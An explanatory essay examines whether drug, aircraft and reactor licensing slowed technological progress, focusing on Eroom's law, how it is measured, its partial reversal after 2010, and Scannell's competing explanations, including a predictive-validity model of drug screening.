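# Has regulation slowed technological progress? Eroom's law and the evidence from drugs, aviation and energy

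## How drugs, aircraft and reactors are licensed, and how licensing could slow progress

A company that develops a new medicine, aircraft or nuclear reactor in the United States must use evidence to persuade a federal agency that the product meets a legal standard before anyone may buy or use it. This requirement is usually called premarket approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on civil aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on civilian reactors. Most other rich countries have similar agencies.

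By some measures, progress in all three fields slowed after governments tightened these rules in the 1960s and 1970s. Airliners cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and then ordered almost none for three decades. The number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a trend known as Eroom's law. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.) Whether the rules caused any of this depends partly on what the agencies require and when.

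### Drugs

A drug developer first needs permission to test a drug on people. It files an application with the results of animal tests, details of manufacture and a plan for the trials, and FDA reviewers have 30 days to object. They can stop the trial with a "clinical hold", but the FDA's public guide, *Step 3*, describes holds as rare. In September 2026 the agency launched a pilot program that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

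Trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose, and about 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, and 25 to 30% of drugs get through. Together, these rough FDA rates imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. Developers abandon most of the others before the agency's final review.

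The FDA bases its decision on large Phase 3 trials, called pivotal trials. After these trials, the developer submits a new drug application containing every study it has done, including those on animals. Reviewers can refuse to accept an incomplete application. Otherwise they have six to ten months to decide, according to FDA's *Step 4*, and during that time inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The agency sometimes consults a committee of outside experts. It may also ask for more studies, and some developers then drop the drug.

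The statute requires "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades the FDA usually took the plural to mean two trials. Since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease. In February 2026 the agency's head of biological products and its commissioner announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would now be the norm. The FDA followed in June with draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is not binding, and the statute has not changed. The law firm Arnold & Porter nonetheless thinks the draft could leave the FDA having to justify any demand for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating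 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

### Aircraft

Under federal aviation regulations (eCFR), the approval of a design, the approval of a factory and the certificate for an individual aircraft are separate.

The FAA must first approve an aircraft's design, which it does by issuing a type certificate. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the maker begins by briefing the agency on the proposed aircraft and applying for the certificate. Engines and propellers need type certificates too, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. The maker and the agency then agree which safety standards apply, normally those in force on the date of the application. If the standards do not cover a feature of the design, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. The maker uses analysis, ground tests and test flights to show that it meets each requirement. Engineers employed by the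 maker and authorised by the FAA do much of the checking.

The certification textbook *Airworthiness* points out that a type certificate does not allow anyone to fly. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, and a production certificate saves a lot of work in getting one. Once the FAA has audited and approved a factory's quality system, the maker can obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds there "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

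Operating rules are separate from design standards and cover crews, maintenance, noise and where an aircraft may fly. In 1973 the FAA barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, so a supersonic airliner could meet every design standard and still have few profitable routes.

### Reactors

The older of the NRC's two long-standing routes has two steps. A utility first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design, a safety analysis and an environmental report. While it builds, it applies for an operating licence based on the final design. The owner therefore spends most of the money before it knows whether it will be allowed to run the plant. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished its reactor in the mid-1980s, but state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never entered commercial service.

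Under the newer route, which the NRC created in 1989, a combined licence authorises construction and, subject to conditions, operation. The applicant can use a standard design that the commission has already certified and a site that it has already cleared. Before the owner loads fuel, the commission must find that the finished plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence. This moves disputes to before construction starts. It also makes changes harder, since a builder that departs from the licensed design may need a licence amendment during construction.

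The three systems differ in how widely a company can spread the cost of a permission. One drug approval covers every pill of that drug, and one type certificate may cover thousands of aircraft. A reactor licence covers one plant at one site, so the company must pay much of the cost again for each new plant.

### How rules can slow innovation

The most obvious way licensing could slow progress is through its direct cost. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* repeats figures from one drug company, Parke-Davis, whose submission for a new product ran to 27 pages in 1938, 73 in 1948 and 430 in 1958. In 1962 a contraceptive took 12,370 pages, and in 1968 an anaesthetic took about 72,000. This growth can't simply be attributed to the drug law of 1962, which added proof of effectiveness to proof of safety. The steepest part, nearly thirtyfold, came between 1958 and the year the law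 passed, and a contraceptive for healthy women would call for heavy testing under any law. Page counts are also a poor measure of cost. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial. A company would have to run some trials anyway to convince doctors and insurers, so the cost of regulation is only what it spends beyond that.

Delay costs money even when nobody does any extra work. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a firm that spends $100 million and waits ten years for its first sale must earn back about $260 million. Two more years of waiting raise that to about $314 million. Drug companies also lose patent time, because the patent usually starts early in development and keeps running during the years of testing. American law gives back only part of that time.

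A firm may also not know what the regulator will require. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review of research on technology rules, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue that this uncertainty does more consistent harm than the rules themselves. When a firm cannot recover an investment, waiting for clarity is often rational. They cite a finding that the first medical device of its kind spends about a third longer in American review than the devices that follow it, and that the gap shrinks when the regulator publishes objective guidance. But a licensing system that relies on expert judgement is uncertain by its nature, so some of the harm they attribute to uncertainty is caused by regulation itself.

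The FDA provided an example in 2026. Makary had announced several policies in journal articles, and the International Bar Association's *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* objected that a change as large as the one-trial default belonged in formal guidance. Makary resigned, and in July his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from policies issued that way, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. A member's statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), hostile to Makary, complained that researchers could not tell what was official policy, and that the FDA had reversed itself and demanded a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. By December Diamantas was also leaving, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported the appointment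 of the year's third chief. The one-trial default survived as draft guidance, but a company planning a four-year trial in the spring of 2026 could not have known that it would.

Some rules ban an activity outright, such as supersonic flight over land. Their effect is hard to see in the records because firms do not start developing products they could not sell.

Finally, rules can protect established firms. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large firms, and established firms already have lawyers, test data and approved products. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report a study of the European Union's data-protection law across 61 countries, which found that profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to European markets. Small technology firms had larger declines, while large providers of IT services had no significant decline. In aviation, a manufacturer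 can often amend an old type certificate instead of applying for a new one, which favours companies that own old designs and favours modest changes to those designs.

### How rules can help it

Licensing can also make a market work better. According to Seidman, patients in an unregulated market for medicines cannot judge the product, doctors choose it but do not pay for it or suffer the illness, and both depend on the seller for information. He notes that manufacturers made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in the loosely regulated markets of Latin America than in the United States. A firm that invents a good drug gains little if buyers cannot tell it from a useless one, and a trusted approval helps them tell the difference.

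The same trust can increase demand. Leaders of the young American aviation industry lobbied for the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought the public would not fly without one. A rule against one product also creates a market for its replacement. Michael Porter argued in 1991 for a strong version of this idea, now called the Porter hypothesis, in which well-designed environmental rules can prompt enough invention to pay for themselves. The European data law also raised demand for technologies that protect privacy.

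### Fewer, later or dearer

"Slower progress" can mean that fewer inventions appear, that the same inventions appear later, or that each one costs more. People who argue about regulation often shift between these meanings, but any one of the three can happen without the others.

Suppose an industry spends $10 billion a year and brings out ten new drugs, and then a rule doubles the research cost of each drug. If firms keep their budgets fixed, they bring out only five drugs a year, and patients lose the other five. If firms double their budgets, patients still get ten drugs, and investors or buyers pay the difference. The number of drugs per billion dollars halves in both cases. Eroom's law is based on this kind of measure, so we cannot tell from it alone whether patients lost any drugs.

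If the rule only adds two years of waiting, approvals stop for two years and then return to ten a year. Every new medicine still reaches patients two years late, but a researcher who counts annual approvals a decade later will not detect the delay.

Value is a further complication. If the five missing drugs did not work, their loss is what the rule was for.

### The missing comparison

The ideal way to measure a rule's effect would be to observe the same industry over the same years without the rule. Since that is impossible, researchers use substitute comparisons. These are weakest where rules are strictest, because governments tighten rules just after other events, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the rules.

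The thalidomide disaster of 1961, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, led to the American drug law of 1962. It also frightened drug companies and doctors, who might well have become more careful even without a new law. And the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, as the FDA told a Senate subcommittee in 1973. The effect of regulation is also hard to separate from other causes in nuclear power, because the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules just as interest rates soared and growth in electricity demand fell. The ban on overland supersonic flight came in the same year as the first oil shock, which hurt Concorde because it burned so much fuel.

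Comparing the United States with other countries can understate the effect of a strict American drug rule. Drug companies everywhere design their trials with the American market in mind, so the rule can reduce the supply of new drugs in Britain too.

### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless product (false approval) or by blocking or delaying a good one (false rejection). With the same evidence, a stricter standard reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Prasad and Makary give the usual arithmetic for false approvals: an inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But a good drug with a 90% chance of success in each trial passes both only 81% of the time.

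Which error is worse depends on the product. In the 1970s, an FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the FDA approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, under strict controls on its use in pregnancy.

Officials feel more pressure to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid blocking a good one. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and their families can testify, while the people a missing drug would have saved mostly never learn of it. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a new drug, but that hearings into approvals were too many to count. Seidman also describes an official, deeply suspicious of drug companies, who had the power to block heart medicines. The FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.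 When its managers reorganised the staff and approvals resumed, Congress held hearings into whether the agency had given in to industry.

Schmidt had an interest in saying this, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the same senators that pressure from industry was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups. The imbalance can also change. People waiting for a treatment can make themselves visible, as AIDS activists did when they besieged the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 2024 Congress told the NRC to amend its mission so that regulation does not needlessly limit nuclear power. Still, regulators do have this incentive, and it would explain a regulatory ratchet, in which rules tighten after each accident or scandal and rarely loosen. Measurement is needed to determine how much innovation this has prevented.

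### What each kind of evidence can show

No measure of technological progress is very good. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that research spending can rise because compliance costs more, that patent counts vary from industry to industry, and that studies of start-ups mostly cover the ones that survived. The choice of method matters as much as the choice of measure. Difference-in-differences, a method mentioned in the table, compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change over the same period in a similar but unaffected group.

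| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trends | When progress slowed, and by how much | The cause |
| Models of research | Which causes could produce a slowdown of that size | Whether those causes were at work |
| Before-and-after studies | Whether output changed when a rule did | What else changed at that time |
| Comparisons between countries | Whether products arrive later, or never, under stricter rules | Other national differences, and effects that cross borders |
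| Rule changes that hit some products (difference-in-differences) | The effect of one rule, if both groups would otherwise have moved together | The effect of the whole system, and whether firms merely moved their effort to the other group |
| Cost records | Where the money and time went | How much firms would have spent without the rule |
| Case histories | How a rule stopped or changed a particular project | How typical that project was |

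## The long-run record in drugs: how Eroom's law is measured and whether it still holds

Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist turned stock-market analyst, and three colleagues described the trend in 2012 in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. People had been complaining about slowing drug research for decades, and *Nature* had published an article on what was slowing it down in 1980. The 2012 paper added a single measure covering sixty years and the name "Eroom's law", which stuck. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell writes that the name draws attention to a contrast: many tools of drug research, such as DNA sequencing and the automated screening of compounds, became far better or cheaper over the same decades, yet new drugs cost more and more to develop.

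### How the series is built

For each year from 1950 to 2010, Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They counted new molecular entities, which are mostly small molecules made by chemical synthesis, and new biologics, which are medicines such as antibodies made in living cells. They left out generics and new versions of old drugs. The spending figures came mainly from annual surveys by PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug companies. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the ratio fell in a nearly straight line, which means it fell at a nearly constant percentage rate.

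A ratio that halves every 9 years halves 6.7 times in 60 years, a fall of about 100-fold. The 2012 paper gave the total as about 80-fold, or one halving every 9.5 years, and Scannell's later essay gave it as "roughly a hundredfold". The difference is only rounding. At either rate, a dollar of research bought about 7% less each year.

The team also checked whether the pattern depended on their choices. They measured the rate of decline over separate ten-year windows and got fairly similar rates. They then matched each year's approvals with spending from five years earlier, since little of the money behind a drug approved in 1990 was spent in 1990, and still found a decline. This second check is weaker than it looks, because a lag changes the rate of decline only if the growth rate of spending changes. If spending grows by a steady 8% a year, using the figure from five years earlier raises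 the ratio of approvals to spending by the same 47% every year and leaves the rate of decline unchanged.

### Spending grew and approvals did not

Scannell reports that new drug approvals ranged between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010. Because approvals were roughly flat, the hundredfold fall in approvals per dollar mostly reflects a roughly hundredfold rise in real research spending, which grew 8% a year for sixty years.

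The hundredfold fall in the ratio also does not measure how many drugs patients lost, to regulation or to anything else, because the industry could not have kept up the 1950 ratio even without regulation. At that ratio, the research budget of 2010 would have produced about 2,500 new drugs in a single year. Laboratories would have been pursuing the same ideas, and there would not have been enough patients for the trials.

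### Looking for regulation in the chart

Two short-term changes in the ratio are obviously connected with the FDA. The ratio dipped after the drug law of 1962, and it rose in the late 1990s, when the agency used new fees from drug companies to clear a backlog of applications. The rise shows how a change in review speed affects this measure. The ratio went up for a few years as the FDA cleared the backlog of finished drugs, and then the decline continued.

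In the decades between, the line keeps falling, which a single law cannot easily explain. Suppose the 1962 law had permanently doubled the research cost of every new drug. The ratio would have halved over a few years and then kept falling at its old rate. The fall to 2010 was nearly seven halvings, so even a law with that effect would account for only about a seventh of it. And if the ratio halved every nine years from 1950, it had already fallen by about 60% by 1962.

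Regulation can therefore explain the slope only if the rules kept tightening. Scannell and colleagues proposed such tightening as one of their four causes, which they called the "cautious regulator". Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, dates its start to the 1962 law. To produce Eroom's law on its own, tightening would have had to raise the cost of a new drug by an average of 8% a year for six decades, including the dozen years before 1962. That seems unlikely, though tightening could well explain part of the slope.

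The steady slope does not rule out regulation as a cause of the decline either. The chart covers a hundredfold range, so a rule that prevented three of every ten new drugs would shift the line by less than a tenth of the chart's height. Approvals often change by more than that from one year to the next, so a reader of the chart might not notice the loss. Several causes acting at different times could also produce a straight line.

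### The turn after 2010

The 2012 paper used data up to 2010, which turned out to be about the low point. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel and colleagues including Scannell, reported the upturn. On *Journal Club*, a venture capital firm's podcast, Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) took this to mean that costs had stabilised. Scannell describes the upturn as modest compared with the earlier fall.

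By a rough calculation, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, a review of FDA approvals, gives an average of 25 new drugs a year for 2000–2010, 34 for 2011–2017 and about 50 for 2018–2024. Based on the PhRMA figures in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, the large companies' research spending rose from about $63 billion in 2008 to $81 billion in 2019, in 2018 dollars. Approvals therefore doubled while spending rose by little more than a quarter.

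If the old trend had continued, the ratio would have been about 0.17 by 2019. The industry was getting three or four times as many drugs per dollar as Eroom's law predicted, but it had reversed less than one of the nearly seven halvings. Even this may overstate the recovery, because the spending figures are adjusted for inflation using an index of medical prices, which rose faster than prices in general. An ordinary price index would show more growth in spending.

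Data on individual projects suggest the improvement is real. *The endless frontier*, a study of more than 50,000 research projects between 1990 and 2017, found that drugs had recently been failing less often at every stage of clinical testing. Companies had also become quicker at identifying projects to drop.

Much of the gain came in rare diseases. Many of these diseases come from a fault in a single gene, and modern genetics lets researchers identify the fault, find patients who share it and build laboratory models that mimic the disease. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* also credits genetics with much of the recovery, in cancer as well as rare disease. Regulators often accept smaller trials when a disease has few patients, so part of the gain may reflect what the FDA requires.

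Scannell, drawing on Ringel and colleagues, reports that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose. This could cancel the whole improvement. For example, if drugs per research dollar rose by half but the average new drug suited a third fewer patients, the number of eligible patients per dollar would not change. These patients often had no treatment before, so the new drugs may benefit each of them greatly. But the improvement looks more like a shift towards problems where research is effective than a general recovery in research productivity.

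### Approvals and spending now

The FDA's drug centre approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Approvals since 2016 have averaged about 47 a year, ranging from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* calls the 2025 figure slightly low and attributes it to the new American administration, but a drop from 50 the year before to 46 is well within normal yearly variation.

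Approvals then picked up. Van Arnum (2026), in *Mid-Year Review*, counted 24 by 7 July 2026, against 19 by the middle of 2025, and FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 by 11 September. At that pace the full-year total would be about 57, close to the highest of the past decade. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 novel approvals between July and September, although this count may not follow the FDA's definition exactly. The agency had three chiefs that year, but the rise is weak evidence about their policies because most of these drugs entered trials years earlier.

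Observers disagree about the recent trend in drugs per dollar. Scannell told Lubroth that the ratio has "bumped around flat" since 2010. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, published in a biotechnology investor's newsletter, The Century of Biology, claims that the decline has "steadily continued" and attributes this claim to Scannell. Scannell's description seems the better guide because the series is his own.

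The decline in drug approvals per dollar of R&D stopped around 2010, reversed slightly over the following decade, and has not clearly resumed. It could resume, however, because approvals have shown no upward trend since about 2017, just as they showed none for most of the period before 2010. If they stay near 50 a year, any growth in real spending will reduce approvals per dollar, and a return to 8% growth would bring back the full rate of decline described by Eroom's law.

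### What the count leaves out

Every approval counts as one, whatever the drug is worth. The FDA's 46 approvals for 2025 include the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening genetic disease, and Keytruda Qlex, a new injectable form of a cancer antibody that had been on sale since 2014. The 2026 list includes a tracer for brain scans. By Van Arnum's figures, tirzepatide, the diabetes and obesity drug sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, brought in $12.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but it counts the same as a drug for a disease with a few hundred patients.

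The drug centre's count leaves out some of the most valuable products, including the Covid vaccines. Our World in Data's *New drugs approved in the United States* (2025) notes that the count excludes vaccines and blood products, which a separate FDA centre handles. Adding that centre's approvals raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58.

There is no sign that the average new drug has become a hundred times more valuable since 1950, which would have offset the decline that Eroom's law describes. Scannell thinks most new drugs offer marginal clinical gains, and Manfouo and Seifert (2025) observe in *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* that many add little for patients.

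The ratio also compares approvals for all companies with spending reported only by PhRMA's members. The Century of Biology reports that small companies now account for roughly two of every three submissions for Phase 1 trials. When a small company outside PhRMA wins approval for a drug, the approval count rises, but the spending total may leave out what that company and its failed rivals spent. As small companies' share of research grows, this makes recent research look more productive than it was.

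*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* partially checks PhRMA's figures by comparing them with a government survey of the whole industry. Between 2008 and 2019, research spending rose by 28% in PhRMA's figures and by 26% in the government's. If the government survey covers most of the firms missing from PhRMA's figures, their absence can't have distorted the spending trend much over those years. The two sources disagree about sales, which rose by 10% in PhRMA's figures and fell by 16% in the government's.

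The standard for approval has also changed. Counts from before the 1962 law include medicines that nobody had proved to work. Part of the later fall in the ratio comes from useless drugs dropping out of the count, which is a benefit of regulation but counts as a loss under Eroom's law. The standard has since loosened for some products. In 2025, 33 of the 46 new drugs went through at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development or review.

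The choice of inflation adjustment matters over so long a period. Suppose scientists' wages and the other prices charged by laboratories and hospitals rose 2% a year faster than prices in general. The same amount of research would then have cost 3.3 times as much by 2010, even after adjusting for general inflation, and the hundredfold fall would shrink to about thirtyfold. Such corrections can make the decline much smaller, but removing it would take several large ones in the same direction.

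### Other measures of productivity

Several alternatives to drugs per dollar also show a decline, though not always in the same years.

| Measure | Up to about 2010 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs per billion dollars | Fell about 100-fold from 1950 | Flat, or up modestly |
| New drugs approved per year | Mostly 20 to 30 | Roughly doubled, then levelled off |
| Financial return on research | High and steady until about 2000, then falling | Lower, with a possible recent rise |
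| Cost per approved drug | Rose steeply | Up 43% from 2009 to 2018 by one estimate |
| Health gained per dollar | No reliable series | No reliable series |

Investors care about profit per dollar, not the number of drugs. Scannell's essay estimates this by treating research as a long-term investment, as accountants treat a factory. By this measure, the return on shareholders' money at American drug and biotechnology firms has fallen since about 2000 and is now about the same as in other industries. The consultancy Deloitte also found falling returns, using companies' internal project data. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but now they are smaller than its research spending. Scannell told Lubroth that recent returns were probably below what investors could expect elsewhere for the same risk, with perhaps a small lift from the new obesity drugs.

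The trend implies that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about twentyfold between 1960 and 2000, yet returns stayed high because profits grew along with research costs. This complicates a simple explanation based on regulation. Whatever its effect on the cost of a drug, the 1962 law did not make drug research a bad investment for the industry as a whole in those decades. Buyers paid enough to cover the rising cost, and good returns gave companies strong reason to expand their budgets.

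The cost per approved drug should mirror Eroom's law, since 0.6 drugs per billion dollars equals about $1.7 billion per drug, but estimates vary widely. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* gives a range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, and Manfouo and Seifert cite $6.7 billion for 2020. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known studies. Wouters and colleagues estimated a mean of $1.3 billion from public accounts for 63 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies. DiMasi and colleagues estimated $2.8 billion from confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies. Larger companies seem to run more expensive trials, and DiMasi's team assumed a higher failure rate. The return that investors forgo while they wait makes up a third to a half of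 many estimates.

The 43% rise between 2009 and 2018, also from *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs*, seems to contradict the improvement in drugs per dollar over the same years. Both could be right, because the cost of a drug approved in 2018 includes spending from the previous decade or more, so this measure would show an improvement in research late. Samples of companies can also mislead. Scannell points out that firms tend to enter them after a big success and then drift back towards the average, which can look like a decline even when the industry as a whole has not changed.

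Health gained per research dollar would be the best measure, but Scannell doubts anyone can calculate it with much precision. Doctors learn over years or decades how to use a drug well, and diagnosis and surgery improve at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of a patient's extra life is due to the drug. Health gained per dollar may have fallen much less than drugs per dollar, or much more.

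## Why research yields less per dollar: the rival explanations and the models behind them

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, describe how much the tools of drug research improved while its productivity fell. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing is over a billion times faster than it was in the 1970s. Either something outweighed these gains, or they mattered less than people thought. In their 2012 paper, Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes of the decline, only one of which is regulation.

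### Scannell's four causes

One proposed cause is the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell new pop songs if all the old Beatles records were free and nobody ever tired of them. Medicine is in roughly that position. When a drug's patent expires, other companies make cheap copies, and doctors go on prescribing them for decades because the drug still works as well as it did. A company with a new drug for high blood pressure or stomach ulcers has to compete with good treatments that cost very little. The stock of old drugs keeps improving, so the problem gets worse even if scientists are as good as ever at finding new drugs.

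The "cautious regulator" is the regulatory ratchet applied to drugs.

Companies also habitually added money and staff to research, which Scannell and colleagues called the "throw money at it" tendency. Research had paid well for decades, and the first company to launch a new type of drug often earns the most, so spending heavily to be first seemed reasonable. But if five companies pursue the same idea, the industry pays for five programmes and patients may get only one or two useful drugs. If this habit is a large part of the problem, companies could cut their budgets without losing many drugs. However, the habit is a better explanation for the rise in spending than for why the extra money achieved so little.

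The last of the four is over-reliance on mass screening, or the "basic research–brute force bias". Companies used to test fairly small numbers of compounds on animals or living tissue. From the 1980s they moved towards screening huge libraries of compounds against a single protein that biologists had linked to a disease. Scannell and colleagues think the industry overestimated how much this would improve a drug's chances in patients. But by 1980 the ratio of new drugs to spending had already been falling for thirty years, so the change could have prolonged the decline but not started it.

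### How old drugs make the regulator look stricter

Cheap old drugs can also account for some of the caution that people blame on regulators. Regulators and doctors will accept serious side effects from a drug for a disease with no other treatment, but not when a safe alternative exists, so each good drug raises the standard for the next one.

An effective drug also makes the next trial bigger. Suppose 20% of untreated patients die during a trial, and a new drug cuts this to 12%. A trial against a placebo needs about 440 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. Once that drug is the usual treatment, it would be unethical to withhold it, so researchers have to compare any later drug with it. If a later drug cuts deaths from 12% to 10%, a trial needs about 5,100 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting the benefit. That is nearly twelve times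 as many, although the regulator's statistical standard hasn't changed.

An accountant would record the whole increase as the cost of FDA-required trials. Abolishing the requirement would not save all that money, because doctors and insurers would still want to know whether the new drug was better than the cheap existing one. The FDA can, however, choose to accept a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that needs fewer patients, or ask only for evidence that the new drug is about as good as the old one. Rising trial costs are therefore poor evidence of a stricter regulator unless the researcher also knows what treatments were already available.

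### Low-hanging fruit

Many people prefer the simpler explanation that scientists found the easy drugs first, an idea economists were already debating in the 1970s. Scannell and colleagues considered this "low-hanging fruit" explanation but ranked it below their four causes.

Scannell and Bosley give several reasons for doubting the low-hanging fruit explanation. People who use it rarely define the fruit. They may also underestimate how hard the old discoveries were, because discoveries look easy in hindsight. The argument can also be circular. If the only evidence that the remaining drugs are hard to find is that research finds fewer of them per dollar, the explanation just restates Eroom's law.

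They also think people confuse the loss of easy discoveries with the Beatles problem. An old drug can make an undiscovered drug less valuable without making it any harder to discover. When a patent expires, for example, a cheap generic reduces what a company can earn from a rival drug, so research on that disease should become less attractive. Expiry should make no difference if the only trouble is that the easy discoveries have gone.

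The charge of circularity is a fair criticism of the evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false. Scannell and Bosley themselves end up with a version of the explanation in which good tests ran out.

### Predictive validity

A company cannot try millions of compounds on patients, so it uses laboratory and animal tests to choose a few. The predictive validity of such a test is how closely its ranking of drug candidates matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. Scannell and Bosley measure it with a correlation coefficient, where 0 means the test gives no information and 1 means it ranks the candidates perfectly.

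In their model every candidate has two scores. *Y* is its score on the test, and *R* is how well it would do in patients, which the company doesn't yet know. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. The company takes a candidate forward if *Y* reaches a threshold *y*. The drug succeeds if *R* reaches a threshold *r*, usually the standard for approval. The chance that a chosen candidate succeeds is then

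P(*R* ≥ *r* | *Y* ≥ *y*) = P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

Mass screening changes *y*. Testing 100,000 compounds instead of 10,000 lets a company keep only the best one in 100,000, rather than the best one in 10,000.

Suppose that 1% of all candidates would succeed in patients. The formula gives these success rates for the candidates that the company selects:

| Test's correlation with results in patients | Keeping the best 1 in 10,000 | Keeping the best 1 in 100,000 |
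|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the success rate from 21% to 28%. Improving the correlation by 0.1 raises the success rate to 35% with no extra screening. To reach 35% by screening alone, the company would have to test nearly 80 times as many compounds. If the test is almost useless, extra screening achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over much of the range they examined, and often when they replaced the bell curve with other distributions. They suspect most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

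Using several mediocre tests in a row doesn't make up for lacking a good one. In one example, a tenth of all candidates would succeed in patients and each test passes the top tenth. A company with one test that has a 0.9 correlation with results in patients screens 14 candidates for every good drug it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. Adding a test can lower the success rate if the new test mostly repeats an earlier one and predicts results in patients poorly.

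The model can also compare the effects of bad tests and strict regulators, because a stricter regulator raises *r*. Suppose the regulator becomes so strict that only 0.5% of candidates could succeed, half as many as before. If the test's correlation is 0.4 and only the best 1 in 10,000 candidates are selected, the success rate falls from 21% to 14%. A fall in the test's correlation from 0.40 to 0.33 would reduce the success rate by the same amount, but probably nobody would notice it, whereas everyone in the industry would know about the new rule.

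This shows that a decline in predictive validity could have done a lot of harm, but it doesn't establish that such a decline occurred. Scannell and Bosley call the decline a hypothesis and admit that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, because that would mean giving patients large numbers of drugs, including ones that had done badly in the laboratory.

Failed trials can also explain only part of Eroom's law, whatever makes drugs fail. Of every hundred drugs that enter human testing now, six or seven succeed. Even if every drug tested in 1950 had succeeded, the higher failure rate would have raised the cost of a successful drug only about fifteenfold. The rest of the hundredfold rise must have come from spending more for each drug that enters trials, whether on the trials themselves or on the laboratory work beforehand. Bad tests could have increased the laboratory spending too,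 but they don't by themselves make a trial more expensive.

### Why good tests retire themselves

Scannell and Bosley argue that the tests researchers use have become less valid, despite great improvements in laboratory science, because researchers stop using the best tests once they succeed. When a test predicts results in patients well, companies soon use it to find drugs that work. After the patents on those drugs expire, cheap generics treat the disease well, and companies can earn little from finding another drug. Researchers then move to diseases that still lack a treatment, many of which lack one because the tests for them are bad.

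Researchers have good tests for drugs against infections. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish and then in a mouse has a reasonable chance of killing them in a person, and companies found many antibiotics this way. Stroke is at the other extreme. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, researchers have found no evidence that results from animal studies of stroke carry over to patients, despite massive investment. They still use the animals because they have nothing better. The average quality of the tests in use can therefore fall even if no single test gets worse.

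This ties predictive validity to the Beatles problem, because generics make a good test commercially useless. It also fits the modest recovery after 2010, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for some cancers and rare diseases.

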